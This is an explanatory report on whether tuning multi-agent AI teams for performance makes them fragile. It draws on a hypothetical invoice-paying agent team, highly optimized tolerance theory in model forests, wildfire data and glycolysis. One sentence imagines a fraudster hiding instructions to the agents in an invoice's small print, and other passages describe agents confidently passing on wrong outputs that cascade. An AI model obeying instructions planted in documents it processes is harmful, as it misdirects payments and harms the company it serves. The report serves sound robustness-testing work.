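# The robust-yet-fragile tradeoff in multi-agent AI systems

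## The question and the terms needed to answer it

A system is robust yet fragile when it withstands the disturbances its designers planned for but is unusually sensitive to some others. Researchers use the phrase in the study of complex engineered and biological systems. In *Contrasting Views of Complexity and Their Implications For Network-Centric Infrastructures*, Alderson and Doyle (2010) argue that robustness and fragility are linked, because the automatic controls that keep such a system steady under normal conditions can do extreme damage if they fail or if an intruder takes them over. Developers now tune teams of AI agents hard for performance. It is not obvious whether the tuning makes these teams fragile in the same way or whether they fail for unrelated reasons.

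In a hypothetical but ordinary case, a company uses a team of AI agents to pay its suppliers. One agent, the orchestrator, reads each incoming invoice, divides the work and combines the results. Specialist workers extract the figures, match them to a purchase order and draft the payment. A reviewer approves the draft or sends it back. The developers test the team on 500 old invoices whose correct handling they know, change something, and test it again. They rewrite the workers' instructions, let the reviewer skip invoices from long-standing suppliers, where it almost never finds an error, and redirect the saved effort to the invoices that used to go wrong. After some weeks, the team handles 97% of the test invoices correctly, up from 88%, at the same cost per invoice.

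### What designers tune, and for what

A multi-agent system is a set of AI agents, usually built on language models, that divide a task, exchange messages and act on one another's output. Tian, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *An Outlook on the Opportunities and Challenges of Multi-Agent AI Systems*, give a formal version. Each agent has an internal state (its memory), an input, an output, and a probability rule p from which the next step comes:

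(new state, output) ~ p( · | old state, input)

An agent's input combines the latest outputs of certain other agents with outside feedback, such as a user's request. The topology is a directed graph that determines which agents those are. An arrow from agent j to agent i means that i receives j's output. The topology can change during a run under its own update rule.

Most of what designers adjust can be described in this scheme. A new prompt (the standing instructions an agent works under), a new role or a different underlying model changes an agent's rule p. Adding agents enlarges the set. Adding a reviewer adds both an agent and arrows, and letting work skip the reviewer removes arrows. In a warehouse example from Tian and colleagues, goods pass from a scanner to a picker, a quality checker and a dispatcher, but for an urgent order the dispatcher may go directly to the picker and bypass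 steps treated as non-essential. Designers decide whether a given check is essential, and a score based on speed gives them a reason to decide that it is not.

Teams with an orchestrator are usually arranged as a hub with spokes. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025) point out in *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* that the specialists at the spokes generally cannot see the whole task, so a poor division of labor at the hub affects all of them. In what they call a collaborative swarm, no agent is in charge and messages run in many directions. Mieczkowski, Collins and colleagues (2026) report in *Language model teams as distributed systems* that centralized and decentralized teams have different weak points.

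Designers tune for accuracy, cost and speed, and how the agents are organized can by itself change accuracy substantially. Lattimer, Chong and colleagues (2026), in *The New Science of Managing Agents*, gave one model, GPT-6.1 Sol, 23 of the hardest problems from a mathematics test. Agents working independently solved 8 of them (35%), a team of four solved 13 (57%), and an organization that worked in phases solved 18 (78%). The rise from 8 to 18 is large even for so small a set, but gains this large are not typical. Vals AI's *Do Agent Teams Pay Off?* (2026) compares two models on a coding benchmark, each working alone and as a team, at two levels of reasoning effort. The teams cost 1.8 to 5.1 times as much, and the difference in score was statistically significant in only one of the four comparisons.

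Such teams are in regular use in late 2026. OpenAI and Anthropic both ship built-in support for a lead agent that creates subagents, assigns them parts of a task and combines their results. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin, 2026) describes 1,000 agents that reproduced a computer-checkable proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, using a shared database and several layers of safety controls. However, *Agentic AI early adopters have failed, pivoted, and learned these 3 lessons* (Lazzaro, 2026) reports that large companies are moving toward fewer and more targeted uses of agents in general.

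Plumb (2026), in *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes*, reports on a VentureBeat survey from August 2026. Among respondents whose organizations deploy autonomous agents, 56% already let some changes to live systems through on automated test results alone, without human review, or are preparing to within a year. The figure was 75% in July, and the 19-point drop may partly reflect differences in who answered. Even at 56%, many firms rely or plan to rely on automated tests as the last check on some changes, so no human reviewer would be there to catch a hazard the tests don't cover.

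### Robust in what respect, and against what

Alderson and Doyle call a property of a system robust if it stays the same, by a stated measure, under a stated set of disturbances. A claim of robustness must therefore specify the system, the property, the measure and the disturbances. Fragility is the lack of that constancy, and a claim of fragility must specify the same four things. For example, the invoice team might be called robust if the share of invoices it pays correctly falls by no more than two percentage points when any one worker stops responding. A team could meet that standard and still handle forged letterheads badly or pay invoices a month late.

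Under this definition, many desirable properties are kinds of robustness. Reliability is robustness to component failure, efficiency is robustness to scarce resources, and scalability is robustness to growth. A system can have one without another. For example, a very efficient system may be unreliable because it has no spare components. If the blanks in the definition are not filled in, calling a whole system fragile can only mean that it handles its tradeoffs badly.

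In this report, "the system" means the team of agents. Testing each agent by itself is not enough to determine how the team behaves because, as Reid and colleagues put it, "a collection of safe agents does not guarantee a safe collection of agents."

### Three claims inside the word "fragile"

Calling a tuned system fragile may mean that it suffers large losses from hazards its designers expected, that it is sensitive to flaws in its own design, or that it is sensitive to hazards nobody planned for. Evidence for one of these is not evidence for the others. Carlson and Doyle's *Highly Optimized Tolerance* introduced a theory of the same name, in which optimization itself produces rare, very large losses. The paper lists those losses as one feature of optimized systems and hypersensitivity to "design flaws and unanticipated perturbations" as another. Hypersensitivity to design flaws also needs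 to be distinguished from hypersensitivity to unanticipated perturbations, because different tests reveal them.

An expected hazard is a disturbance whose frequency the designers took into account. Suppose the developers know that one invoice in 500 bundles a quarter's deliveries in a foreign currency. They still aim the checking at smudged scans and missing order numbers, because those cause most of the errors and an hour spent on them raises the accuracy score most. When the team of agents misreads a bundled invoice, the loss is several hundred times the usual one, although every agent did its job as designed. *Power laws and Self-Organized Criticality in Theory and Nature* (2013) describes the underlying tradeoff as a design that favors small, frequent, fairly predictable losses over large losses from rare disturbances. An accuracy score increases the risk of large losses by counting every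 invoice equally, but a score weighted by value might not remove it, since checking takes time that the rare case may not justify.

A design flaw is a defect in the protective structure, such as a gap in a barrier or a reviewer that fails to check the work. Suppose a developer shortens the reviewer's prompt and drops the line about comparing bank details with those on file. The invoices are the same and the workers make no more mistakes than before, but mistakes in the bank details now get through. The damage may be greater in a tuned team than in an untuned one, because the workers may have lost their own checks during tuning, when the reviewer made them redundant.

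An unplanned hazard is a disturbance that the design did not allow for, or one far more frequent than the designers assumed. A fraudster might hide instructions to the agents in an invoice's small print. Or the company might buy a foreign subsidiary, after which a third of its invoices arrive in another currency. The reviewer would skip many of these, as designed, because they come from long-standing suppliers, but that design no longer suits the invoices the company receives.

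A tester can look for large losses from expected hazards by recording the size of every loss over many ordinary runs. To find sensitivity to design flaws, the tester has to weaken a safeguard on purpose. To find sensitivity to unplanned hazards, the tester has to change the inputs or the environment in ways that the tuning did not include.

### Heavy tails and power laws

Two teams can have the same average loss and very different worst cases. For example, two teams might each lose an average of 10 hours of staff time per failure. In one team, the losses follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 3 hours. In the other, every failure takes at least 5 hours, and the chance that a failure takes more than x hours is (5/x)².

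| Chance that a failure costs more than | Bell curve | Power law |
|---|---|---|
| 20 hours | 1 in 2,300 | 1 in 16 |
| 40 hours | less than 1 in 10²³ | 1 in 64 |
| 80 hours | effectively zero | 1 in 256 |

The distribution in the right-hand column has a heavy tail, meaning that very large events are much more common than a bell curve would suggest. It is a power law, a type of heavy-tailed distribution in which the frequency of events falls as a fixed power of their size. Here, each doubling of the hours lost divides the chance of a failure at least that large by four, however large the failure already is. The worst 1% of failures account for 10% of all hours lost, compared with less than 2% under the bell curve.

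Tails like this are easy to miss. A developer who examined fifty failures of the power-law team would have a 45% chance of seeing none above 40 hours.

Power laws are also easy to overinterpret. Alderson and Doyle stress that a power law by itself is not evidence for any particular mechanism. Sums of highly variable quantities tend toward power laws, much as sums of less variable quantities tend toward bell curves, so heavy tails are to be expected wherever variability is high. They add that the common practice of plotting such data as binned frequencies makes it easy to find power laws where none exist. A heavy-tailed record of losses from agent teams would therefore be compatible with fragility caused by tuning, but also with many other explanations.

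### Failing off and failing on

A component "fails off" when it stops working, and "fails on" when it keeps running but does the wrong thing. The terms come from *The "robust yet fragile" nature of the Internet* (Doyle, Alderson and colleagues, 2005). If an invoice worker crashes, the orchestrator gets no reply and can give the job to another worker. If the worker instead returns a tidy table with a wrong total, the orchestrator gets no signal that anything went wrong.

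Designers of fault-tolerant hardware make a similar distinction between crash failures and incorrect computation. *An Infrastructure for Enabling Dynamic Fault Tolerance* notes that a part that can fail in any way needs more complicated protection. The network switches in that design contain duplicate circuits and compare them, so a faulty switch can only fall silent, which in effect turns failing on into failing off.

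Language-model agents are prone to failing on because a fluent wrong answer looks much like a right one. Reid and colleagues illustrate the result with a hypothetical manufacturer. A forecasting agent misreads a chart and reports demand of 105,000 units instead of 10,500, and a purchasing agent then places rush orders for the larger number at premium prices. This is a cascade, a chain in which one agent's error or choice causes further errors or choices by others.

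Duplicates help only if they do not fail in the same way. When several components fail at once for a shared reason, engineers call it a common-cause failure. Alderson and Doyle describe the loss of the Ariane 5 rocket on its first flight. Software crashed the main flight computer shortly after launch, and the backup had failed moments earlier for the same reason.

### What would show that tuning causes fragility

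The Ariane code at fault was left over from the previous rocket, Ariane 4, and was not needed in that phase of the flight. It does not seem to have made the rocket more robust, so it looks like a case of what Alderson and Doyle call gratuitous fragility, which is weakness unrelated to any tradeoff. Agent teams can have gratuitous weaknesses too. When a tuned team fails badly, the failure alone does not show that tuning was responsible, because the team might have failed just as badly before it was tuned.

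To show the tradeoff, a tester would compare the same system before and after tuning, with equal resources, on hazards that the tuning did not cover. For design flaws, the tester disables the same safeguard in both versions. For large losses from expected hazards, both versions do the same ordinary work for long enough to compare the sizes of their losses as well as the averages. In every case the tester should choose the hazards beforehand, because anyone who tries enough strange inputs will eventually find one on which the tuned version does worse by chance.

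Equal resources matter because tuning often changes how much computation a system uses. *Self-Organizing Agent Teams Learn to Reason Together* (Zou, 2026) shows how much this can affect accuracy, though it did not study fragility. Teams that learned how to organize their own work averaged 66.7% on five mathematics and physics benchmarks, against 48.8% for their strongest member. With as much computation as the team, that member reached 58.7%, which closed more than half of the gap. Differences in computation can also distort comparisons of fragility. If developers halve a team's budget while tuning it and the team then misses more frauds, the cause may be that it does less checking. A fair comparison would give an untuned team the same halved budget.

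Tuning can widen the gap between familiar and unfamiliar performance whether or not it makes the team worse on unfamiliar work. Suppose the untuned invoice team handles 88% of familiar invoices correctly and 80% of an unfamiliar batch, and the tuned team handles 97% of the familiar ones. If the tuned team handles only 70% of the unfamiliar batch, tuning has left the company worse off against that hazard, which is clear evidence of a tradeoff. If it handles 85%, the gap has grown from 8 points to 12, but the tuned team is still better on both. Doyle and colleagues found a case of the second kind among model computer networks with identical budgets. One inefficient network carried less traffic intact than the best design did after substantial damage. Evaluations therefore need to report performance under stress as well as the size of the drop.

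Where a tradeoff does exist, designers can usually regain some protection. Carlson and Doyle observe that one can design for additional uncertainties by accepting a lower yield, and that engineers commonly do so by settling for less than peak performance. The price of robustness is the average performance that a designer gives up to make rare large losses smaller or less frequent. In the invoice team, it might be the performance lost by having the reviewer also read the long-standing suppliers' invoices.

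Much of the theory comes from simple models, in which researchers can prove or compute what optimization does. Carlson and Doyle warn that theirs is "emphatically not meant to realistically represent any specific system." Applying results from such models to agent teams is an argument by analogy. A developer can use the analogy to decide which weaknesses to look for, but has to measure a particular team to find out whether it has them and whether tuning caused them.

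## A model forest: how optimizing for yield produces rare large fires

Carlson and Doyle's theory starts with an imaginary forest. A forester decides where to plant trees and where to leave gaps, knowing roughly where fires are likely to start. The developers of the invoice team have much the same problem. Protection uses up resources, and average results improve most when those resources go where trouble is most frequent.

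### Trees, sparks and firebreaks

The forest is a square grid of N × N cells. Each cell holds a tree or is empty. One spark lands on the grid at random. If it hits an empty cell, nothing burns. If it hits a tree, the fire spreads to every tree directly above, below or beside that one, then to the neighbors of those trees, until the whole connected cluster has burned. An unbroken line of empty cells acts as a firebreak.

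Sparks are more likely in some places than in others. The forester knows the probability P(i, j) that the spark will land in row i and column j, for example from the record of past fires. The aim is to maximize the yield Y, which is the average share of the grid that still holds trees after the spark:

Y = ρ − ⟨f⟩

Here ρ is the density (the share of cells with trees before the fire) and ⟨f⟩ is the average share of the grid that burns. Each extra tree raises ρ, but it may also join two clusters, so that one spark burns both.

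The best layout depends on the forecast of where sparks will land. A forester who knew which cell the spark would hit would leave that cell empty and plant all the others. If every cell were equally likely to be hit, the best layout on a large grid would consist of equal patches. The interesting cases are in between, where sparks are common in some areas and rare in others.

### What optimization does to a 32 × 32 grid

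Carlson and Doyle used a 32-by-32 grid in their examples. Sparks were most likely in one corner, and their probability decreased with distance from it, following the tail of a bell curve.

The comparison case is a forest with trees planted at random. With few trees, the clusters are small and the yield rises with density. At a critical density of about 59%, a connected cluster first spans a large grid. Beyond that point, extra trees mostly help fires spread, and the yield falls toward zero. The maximum yield from random planting on a large grid is therefore about 0.59.

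Carlson and Doyle designed forests in two ways. In the first, they planted every cell, cleared straight rows and columns as firebreaks, and searched for the best number and positions of firebreaks. In the second, they started with an empty grid and added one tree at a time, always in the cell that gave the highest expected yield. They compared at most 1,024 options at each step, while the grid has roughly 10³⁰⁸ possible layouts, yet they reached yields above 0.9. The second method is closer to how developers tune a team of agents by trial and error than to a search for a perfect design.

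Both methods produced compact patches of trees with clear barriers between them. The patches were small where sparks were common and large where sparks were rare. In both cases, fire sizes had a power-law tail, even though the sparks followed a bell curve.

The very high yields are partly an artifact of the grid. A firebreak is one cell wide, so a line across the grid uses 3% of the cells when the grid is 32 × 32 but only 0.1% when it is 1,000 × 1,000. Manning, Carlson and Doyle point out in *Highly Optimized Tolerance and Power Laws in Dense and Sparse Resource Regimes* that this share approaches zero as the grid grows without limit, so the forester could eliminate practically all fires. Later versions of the model avoid this by adding a separate penalty for firebreaks or capping their number.

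Carlson and Doyle list four features of systems in a state of highly optimized tolerance (HOT), all of which appear in the forest:

- **High performance and robustness to expected hazards.** The average fire is much smaller than in a random forest of the same density.
- **Extreme sensitivity to design flaws and unplanned hazards.** A single tree growing in a firebreak lets fire through to the next patch. If sparks start to land uniformly on a forest designed for a bell curve, the frequency of fires rises in proportion to their size, so that large fires become more common than small ones.
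- **Specialized structure.** The layout mirrors the forecast, and random planting would almost never produce it.
- **Power laws.** The sizes of the fires have a heavy tail.

Carlson and Doyle call power laws "the least consequential of the four noted HOT features", because randomly planted forests at the critical density have them too, without the other three. Power laws also aren't limited to the layout with the highest yield, since fire sizes still had a heavy-tailed distribution when the two researchers stopped planting at a somewhat lower density.

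### Power laws without a designer

When Carlson and Doyle wrote their paper in 1998, a popular explanation for power laws was self-organized criticality, the idea that some systems drift without tuning toward a critical point, where events of all sizes occur. *Power laws, Pareto distributions and Zipf's law* describes the classic example, another model forest, by Drossel and Schwabl. Trees sprout at random in empty cells, and lightning occasionally strikes and burns a whole cluster. The forest grows denser until fires thin it, and in the long run the sizes of the fires follow a power law.

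The two model forests can produce similar-looking records of losses, but they respond very differently to interference.

| | Self-organized criticality | Highly optimized tolerance |
|---|---|---|
| Layout | Random, and similar at every scale | Compact patches behind firebreaks |
| Density | Near the critical point | Usually well above it |
| One extra tree | Almost no effect on the pattern of fires | Can open a firebreak and join two patches |
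| Sparks land in new places | No effect on the average pattern | Can make large fires the most common kind |

If losses among AI agents arose the way fires do in the random forest, tuning would not be the cause, and removing one particular safeguard would make little difference, but if they arose as in the designed forest, the position of each safeguard would matter a great deal.

The original HOT forest has a single designer, which makes it a reasonable analogy for one company tuning its own team of agents. *Noncooperatively Optimized Tolerance* (2011) replaces that designer with many landowners who each act in their own interest and together determine the layout. This may be a closer analogy for agents that different companies tune separately.

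### Why rare sparks get large patches

Newman, Girvan and Farmer (2002), in *Optimal design, robustness, and risk aversion*, derived the power law mathematically. They replaced the grid with a continuous forest of total area 1, divided into patches by firebreaks. Their result uses five symbols:

- p(r) is the density of sparks at position r, meaning the probability per unit of area that the spark lands there.
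- s(r) is the area of the patch that contains r, and therefore the size of the fire if the spark lands there.
- a is the cost of a unit length of firebreak, measured in lost yield.
- g is a number close to 1 that depends on the shape of the patches.
- d is the number of dimensions, which is 2 for an ordinary forest.

The expected loss to fire is the average of s(r) over all the places where the spark might land, or ∫ p(r) s(r) dr. The cost of firebreaks depends on the edges of the patches. In two dimensions, a square patch of area s has a perimeter of 4√s. Neighboring patches share each firebreak, so each patch accounts for half of that length, or 2√s. Dividing by the area gives 2/√s for each unit of forest, which means that small patches need more firebreak per unit of area. In d dimensions, the corresponding cost per unit of area is agd·s^(−1/d), and the yield is:

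Y = 1 − ∫ p(r) s(r) dr − agd ∫ s(r)^(−1/d) dr

Suppose the forester makes the patches around some point slightly larger. The expected fire loss there rises at the rate p, because a spark now burns more trees. The cost of firebreaks falls at the rate ag·s^−(1+1/d). At the best patch size these two rates are equal:

p = ag·s^−(1+1/d), and therefore **s = (ag/p)^(d/(d+1))**

In two dimensions the exponent is 2/3, so where sparks are 8 times rarer, the best patches are 4 times larger. An acre there contributes half as much to the expected loss, but each fire burns 4 times as much land.

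The frequency of fires of each size depends on where they can start. A fire of size s can start only where the density of sparks is p = ag·s^−(1+1/d), so fires between s and slightly more than s start on land within a narrow band of spark densities. The width of that band is proportional to the derivative of p with respect to s, which varies as s^−(2+1/d). The probability that the spark falls on this land is p times the area of land per unit of spark density times the width of the band.

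For a bell curve in two dimensions, the first two factors always multiply to the same number. Each halving of the spark density adds the same area of land, however low the density already is, so land becomes more plentiful per unit of p exactly as fast as sparks become rarer. Only the width of the band is left to vary:

**frequency of fires of size s ∝ s^−(2+1/d)**

In two dimensions this is s^−5/2. The probability of a fire of at least size s then falls as s^−3/2, so fires at least 100 times larger are 1,000 times rarer. The heavy tail comes from the forester letting patches grow larger where sparks are rarer, not from the sparks themselves, whose bell curve has a very thin tail.

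Other spark distributions with exponential tails give the same power law with small corrections. If the spark distribution is a power law, fire sizes also follow a power law, but with a different exponent. Newman and colleagues checked the derivation by simulating a one-dimensional forest of 10,000 cells and a 128 × 128 grid, using Carlson and Doyle's method of adding one tree at a time. The slopes agreed well with the formula.

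### A forest with a busy half and a quiet half

For example, suppose that one half of a two-dimensional forest gets 1,000 times as many sparks as the other. By the formula, patches in the quiet half should be 1,000^(2/3) = 100 times larger. If each patch in the busy half covers 0.001 of the forest, each patch in the quiet half covers 0.1. The busy half then has 500 patches and the quiet half has 5, and about 91% of the firebreak is in the busy half.

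On average, 1,000 of every 1,001 sparks land in the busy half and one lands in the quiet half. The expected loss is (1,000 × 0.001 + 1 × 0.1)/1,001, or about 0.0011 of the forest. A forester who ignored the forecast and spread the same length of firebreak evenly would get about 300 equal patches. Every fire would burn one patch, so the expected loss would be about 0.0033 of the forest.

If the climate changes and sparks become equally likely everywhere, half of them land among the large patches, and the expected loss in the tuned forest rises to (0.001 + 0.1)/2 = 0.0505. The expected loss with equal patches stays at 0.0033. The tuned forest now loses about 15 times as much as the forest with equal patches, although it loses only a third as much when the forecast is right.

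Even when the forecast is correct, about one spark in 1,000 burns a tenth of the tuned forest. The forester knowingly accepted this risk because adding firebreaks to the quiet half would have left the busy half less protected. With equal patches, no fire burns more than 0.33% of the forest.

A design flaw makes such losses more likely. Suppose there is a gap in the firebreak between one small patch in the busy half and a large patch in the quiet half. About one spark in 500 hits that small patch, and the fire now spreads to the large one. The gap triples the chance of losing a tenth of the forest and raises the expected loss by 18%, to 0.0013. With equal patches, a gap at the same boundary would raise the expected loss by less than 1%. But even with the gap, the tuned forest loses less on average than the untuned one. In this example, the tuned design is worse overall only if the sparks start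 landing in different places.

If the chance that sparks will become uniform is above about 4.5%, equal patches have a lower expected loss than the tuned design. But a forester who estimates the chance at 5% can do better than either design by including that chance in the forecast. Patches in the quiet half are then 11 times as large as those in the busy half, instead of 100 times.

| Design (same length of firebreak) | Patch size in busy half | Patch size in quiet half | Expected loss if the forecast holds | Expected loss if sparks become uniform |
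|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tuned to the forecast | 0.001 | 0.1 | 0.0011 | 0.0505 |
| Tuned with a 5% allowance for uniform sparks | 0.0014 | 0.016 | 0.0014 | 0.0085 |
| Equal patches | 0.0033 | 0.0033 | 0.0033 | 0.0033 |

A small allowance for a hazard removes most of the extra loss and reduces yield modestly. But the forester has to think of the hazard beforehand to make the allowance, so the hazard is no longer unplanned.

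### A forester who is averse to large fires

Newman and colleagues argue that maximizing average yield is a questionable goal even if the forecast is right and the firebreaks have no gaps. They compare it to a classic gambling problem in which a player who maximizes total return is certain to go bankrupt eventually, while a player who accepts a lower return can avoid ruin. Their alternative is "constrained optimization with limited deviations", or COLD. The COLD forester maximizes the average of a utility function, which gives extra weight to large losses:

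u(s) = (1 − s)^α / α

Here s is the share of the forest that burns and α sets the forester's attitude to risk. At α = 1 the forester is risk-neutral, so every lost tree counts the same, and the result is the ordinary HOT design. The lower α is, the more averse the forester is to large fires. At α = −3, for example, losing half the forest is about 19 times as bad as losing a tenth of it, and losing nine tenths is about 2,700 times as bad. For any negative α, losing the whole forest is infinitely bad.

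The COLD forester has the same budget for firebreaks but moves some of them from the small patches to the largest ones. The frequency of small fires still follows the HOT power law, but large fires become much rarer than it predicts. For negative α, the probability of a fire falls to zero as its size approaches that of the whole forest. At α = −5, the power law holds over only about a fifth of the range of fire sizes.

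On a 128 × 128 grid with bell-curve sparks, this protection lowered the mean yield only slightly, from 0.904 for the HOT design to 0.900 at α = −3 and 0.888 at α = −5. The forester's combined losses to fires and empty cells rose by about 4% in the milder case and 17% in the stronger one. Newman and colleagues caution that the reduction in yield "could certainly be larger" in other models, or where firebreaks are expensive.

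Very large losses therefore depend on both optimization and a risk-neutral objective. *Power laws and Self-Organized Criticality in Theory and Nature* likewise notes that the exact shape of the tail depends on what the designer optimizes. A developer who tunes agents for average accuracy has chosen a risk-neutral objective, perhaps without realizing it. But finding a good risk-averse objective for an agent system is a problem in itself.

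Newman and colleagues also conjecture that COLD designs are more robust to design flaws and changes in the spark distribution, because their largest patches are smaller. The two-region forest only weakly supports this. With α = −3 and the same length of firebreak, the patches in the quiet half shrink from 0.1 to 0.082 of the forest, and the expected loss under uniform sparks falls from 0.0505 to 0.041. The 5% allowance for uniform sparks reduced that loss to 0.0085. Risk aversion does little here because this utility function doesn't treat a fire that burns a tenth of the forest as a catastrophe. A forester worried about a wrong forecast would benefit more from changing the forecast than from becoming more averse to large fires.

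### Do real fires fit the theory?

Newman and colleagues' formula does not fit real forests. It predicts a cumulative slope of −3/2, but they cite a measured slope of about −1/2. Under the formula, fires at least 100 times larger should be 1,000 times rarer, but in the records they are only about 10 times rarer. Carlson and Doyle's own simulations had given a slope of about −1. Newman and colleagues were not certain why this differed from their −3/2, but suspected that those simulations produced too little data.

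Another HOT model does predict the observed slope. In the probability-loss-resource model, which Doyle and Carlson published in 2000, the designer divides a fixed budget among categories of events, from common to rare. The best division gives the same relation between probability and size as before, with p proportional to s^−(1+1/d). But p is now the probability of a whole category of fires, and the model has no map on which to measure how much land has each spark density. If the data contain enough different sizes to approximate a smooth curve, the cumulative slope is −1/d, or −1/2 in two dimensions.

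Manning and colleagues reconciled the two predictions with a third model, a one-dimensional forest with a limited number of cuts. Where cuts are close together, fires are small and the slope is −2, as Newman and colleagues' formula predicts for one dimension. Where cuts are far apart, fires are large and the slope is −1, as the probability-loss-resource model predicts. They knew of no clear data that fit the steeper slope, and suggested this may be because people rarely record small events. They also noted that a single optimized system may produce too few different event sizes for a smooth curve, so the match with real data may depend on pooling records from many systems. Because the theory allows both slopes, a match with one of them supports it less than if it had predicted only that one.

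*Wildfires, complexity, and highly optimized tolerance* (Moritz, Morais and colleagues, 2005) gives the most detailed comparison with real fires. It covers four existing catalogs, which included 4,284 fires on US Fish and Wildlife Service land and 298 in the Australian Capital Territory. All four closely matched the probability-loss-resource model with a slope of −1/2, after adjustment for the smallest and largest fires in each. The forest-fire model of self-organized criticality has a slope of −0.15, which means that raising the size threshold 100-fold would only reduce the number of fires above it by about half.

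Moritz and colleagues also examined about 800 fires over 85 years in Los Padres National Forest in California. The median fire burned 0.8 square kilometers and the mean was 12. The largest 15 fires, about 2% of the total, accounted for half the area burned, so anyone who judged the danger from a typical fire would have badly underestimated it.

A good fit does not show that optimization caused the pattern. In a managed forest, people do decide where to put firebreaks and crews. For natural landscapes, *Dynamic Resource Allocation in Disaster Response* describes the tradeoff as one between growth and resilience in fire-adapted plants. But Moritz and colleagues acknowledge that ecologists know of no selection process that acts on whole ecosystems, and that their findings do not prove HOT is the underlying mechanism.

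Moritz and colleagues' own simulations strengthen the doubt. They used HFire, a program that models weather, terrain, fire spread and vegetation regrowth in the Santa Monica Mountains. HFire contains no explicit optimization, yet over 500 simulated years it produced almost the same distribution as the Los Padres record, apart from the two largest fires. Moritz and colleagues suggest that the vegetation may already be well suited to the local fires, so that a realistic simulation reproduces its organization. That is possible, but ordinary weather and fuel could also have produced the distribution by themselves. Self-organized criticality is also still part of the debate. *The Random Domino Automaton on the Bethe Lattice and Power-Law Cluster-Size Distributions* calls the Drossel–Schwabl model obviously oversimplified, but adds that it reproduces some properties of real wildfires well.

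Changing the system tells us more than measuring a slope. When Moritz and colleagues added a flammable foreign grass to the simulation, the grass spread a little further after each fire, until most fires covered nearly the whole landscape. The simulated landscape had withstood frequent fires of the usual kind, but the new grass destroyed the pattern.

Carlson and Doyle propose a general test of this kind, which is to make small rearrangements, change the conditions at the system's boundaries, or replace specialized parts with more random ones. If the behavior changes radically, the system is probably in a HOT state. Their example is water in a pipe. In a straight, smooth pipe, the flow can stay orderly at speeds well above those that cause turbulence in a rough, twisting pipe, but slight roughness or vibration can make it turbulent. Researchers could test AI agents in the same way, and this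 would reveal more about the role of tuning than the power laws they have measured among agents.

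## Cell metabolism: a proved limit on being both efficient and stable

In the forest model, a fire burns once and nothing reacts to it, but many working systems have to keep correcting themselves, and the corrections can cause new problems. The best-studied biological case is glycolysis, the pathway by which cells break down glucose for energy. *Glycolytic Oscillations and Limits on Robust Efficiency* (Chandra, Buzi and Doyle, 2011) proved, for a small model of glycolysis, that the pathway cannot both be efficient and hold the cell's energy supply steady. This limit holds whatever the cell has evolved to do well, whereas the forester's large fires depended on the goal of the optimization.

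### A pathway that spends ATP to make ATP

A cell powers most of its activity with ATP, a molecule that carries energy. Glycolysis uses two ATP molecules to prepare each glucose molecule and later makes four, for a net gain of two. It is therefore autocatalytic, meaning that it needs its own product to run. A cell that is short of ATP can speed up glycolysis, but this initially uses up more ATP.

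Designs of this kind are often efficient but hard to keep stable. *Motifs, Control, and Stability* gives the example of rockets. A toy rocket has large fins that keep it pointing forward but add drag. A modern rocket lacks this passive stability and would tip over if its control system stopped working.

Chandra and colleagues reduced glycolysis to two quantities, the levels of ATP (y) and intermediate products (x). The first reaction, with rate V₁, uses ATP to make intermediates. The second, with rate V₂, turns the intermediates into more ATP than the first used. The rest of the cell uses ATP at a rate of 1 + d, where d is a change in demand.

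Change in x = V₁ − V₂

Change in y = −qV₁ + (q + 1)V₂ − (1 + d)

V₁ = 2y^a/(1 + y^(2h)) and V₂ = 2kx/(1 + y^(2g))

The units make y, V₁ and V₂ all equal to 1 when demand is normal. The five parameters have these meanings:

- **q** is the number of ATP molecules that the pathway invests for each one it gains. In glycolysis, q = 1.
- **a** measures the first reaction's need for ATP as an ingredient. When ATP falls by 1%, the shortage slows the reaction by a%.
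- **h** is the strength of the feedback on the first reaction. ATP inhibits the enzyme responsible, so a 1% fall in ATP also speeds the reaction up by h%.
- **k** is the speed of the second reaction. A cell can raise it by making more enzyme or a more efficient one.
- **g** is the strength of the same kind of feedback on the second reaction.

### Why stronger feedback ends in oscillation

Suppose that demand for ATP rises by a small amount d and stays there. Once the levels settle, x no longer changes, so both reactions run at the same rate. Each round of the pathway yields one ATP, so that rate must be 1 + d. The only thing that can speed up the first reaction is a fall in ATP, and each 1% fall speeds it up by (h − a)%. ATP therefore has to fall by d/(h − a), and the steady-state error, which is the lasting fall in ATP divided by the rise in demand, is:

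**error = 1/(h − a)**

Stronger feedback makes the error smaller. But the levels settle only if small deviations die out, which requires two conditions. The first is that h is greater than a, since otherwise a fall in ATP slows the pathway down and leads to a further fall. The second is:

q(h − a) < k + g(1 + q)

The left side is the harm that the correction does at first. When ATP is low, the first reaction speeds up in proportion to h − a and immediately spends q ATP for each unit of extra speed. On the right are the two effects that damp the deviation. The second reaction converts intermediates at speed k, and its own feedback makes it release more ATP when ATP is low. Combining this condition with the formula for the error gives the tradeoff:

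**error > q/(k + g(1 + q))**

With q = a = 1 and k = 3, the error cannot fall below 1/3 when g = 0, or below 1/5 when g = 1. The table shows the effect of strengthening the feedback. The last two columns give the share of a swing in ATP that remains one cycle later, calculated from the model's equations for small deviations.

| Feedback strength h | Lasting fall in ATP after a 10% rise in demand, if the level settles | Swing left after one cycle, g = 0 | Swing left after one cycle, g = 1 |
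|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10% | 1% | No swings |
| 3 | 5% | 27% | Less than 1% |
| 4 | 3.3% | 100% | 11% |
| 5 | 2.5% | Swings grow | 40% |
| 6 | 2% | Swings grow | 100% |

At h = 4 and g = 0, the cell's energy supply oscillates indefinitely. The first reaction uses too much ATP, intermediates accumulate, and the second reaction replenishes the ATP too late. Feedback then shuts down the first reaction just as it is needed again. Even a temporary loss of ATP can kill a cell. Biologists had long wondered what purpose glycolytic oscillations serve. Chandra and colleagues conclude that in this model they serve none and are a side effect of pushing the error close to its limit.

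### What extra enzyme buys

A cell can lower its minimum error from 1/3 to 1/5 either by raising k from 3 to 5 or by adding feedback on the second enzyme with g = 1. Raising k takes more enzyme or a better one, and adding feedback takes a more complex enzyme. Both increase the resources the cell needs to keep running.

The cell can also accept a larger error to guard against instability. Enzyme levels vary by chance, so k is never quite what it should be. With q = a = g = 1, the pathway is stable for every positive k as long as h stays below 3. A cell that keeps h below 3 has an error of at least 1/2, although at k = 3 it could get close to 1/5. The difference is the accuracy lost to robustness, and most estimates of the real parameters are consistent with cells accepting that loss.

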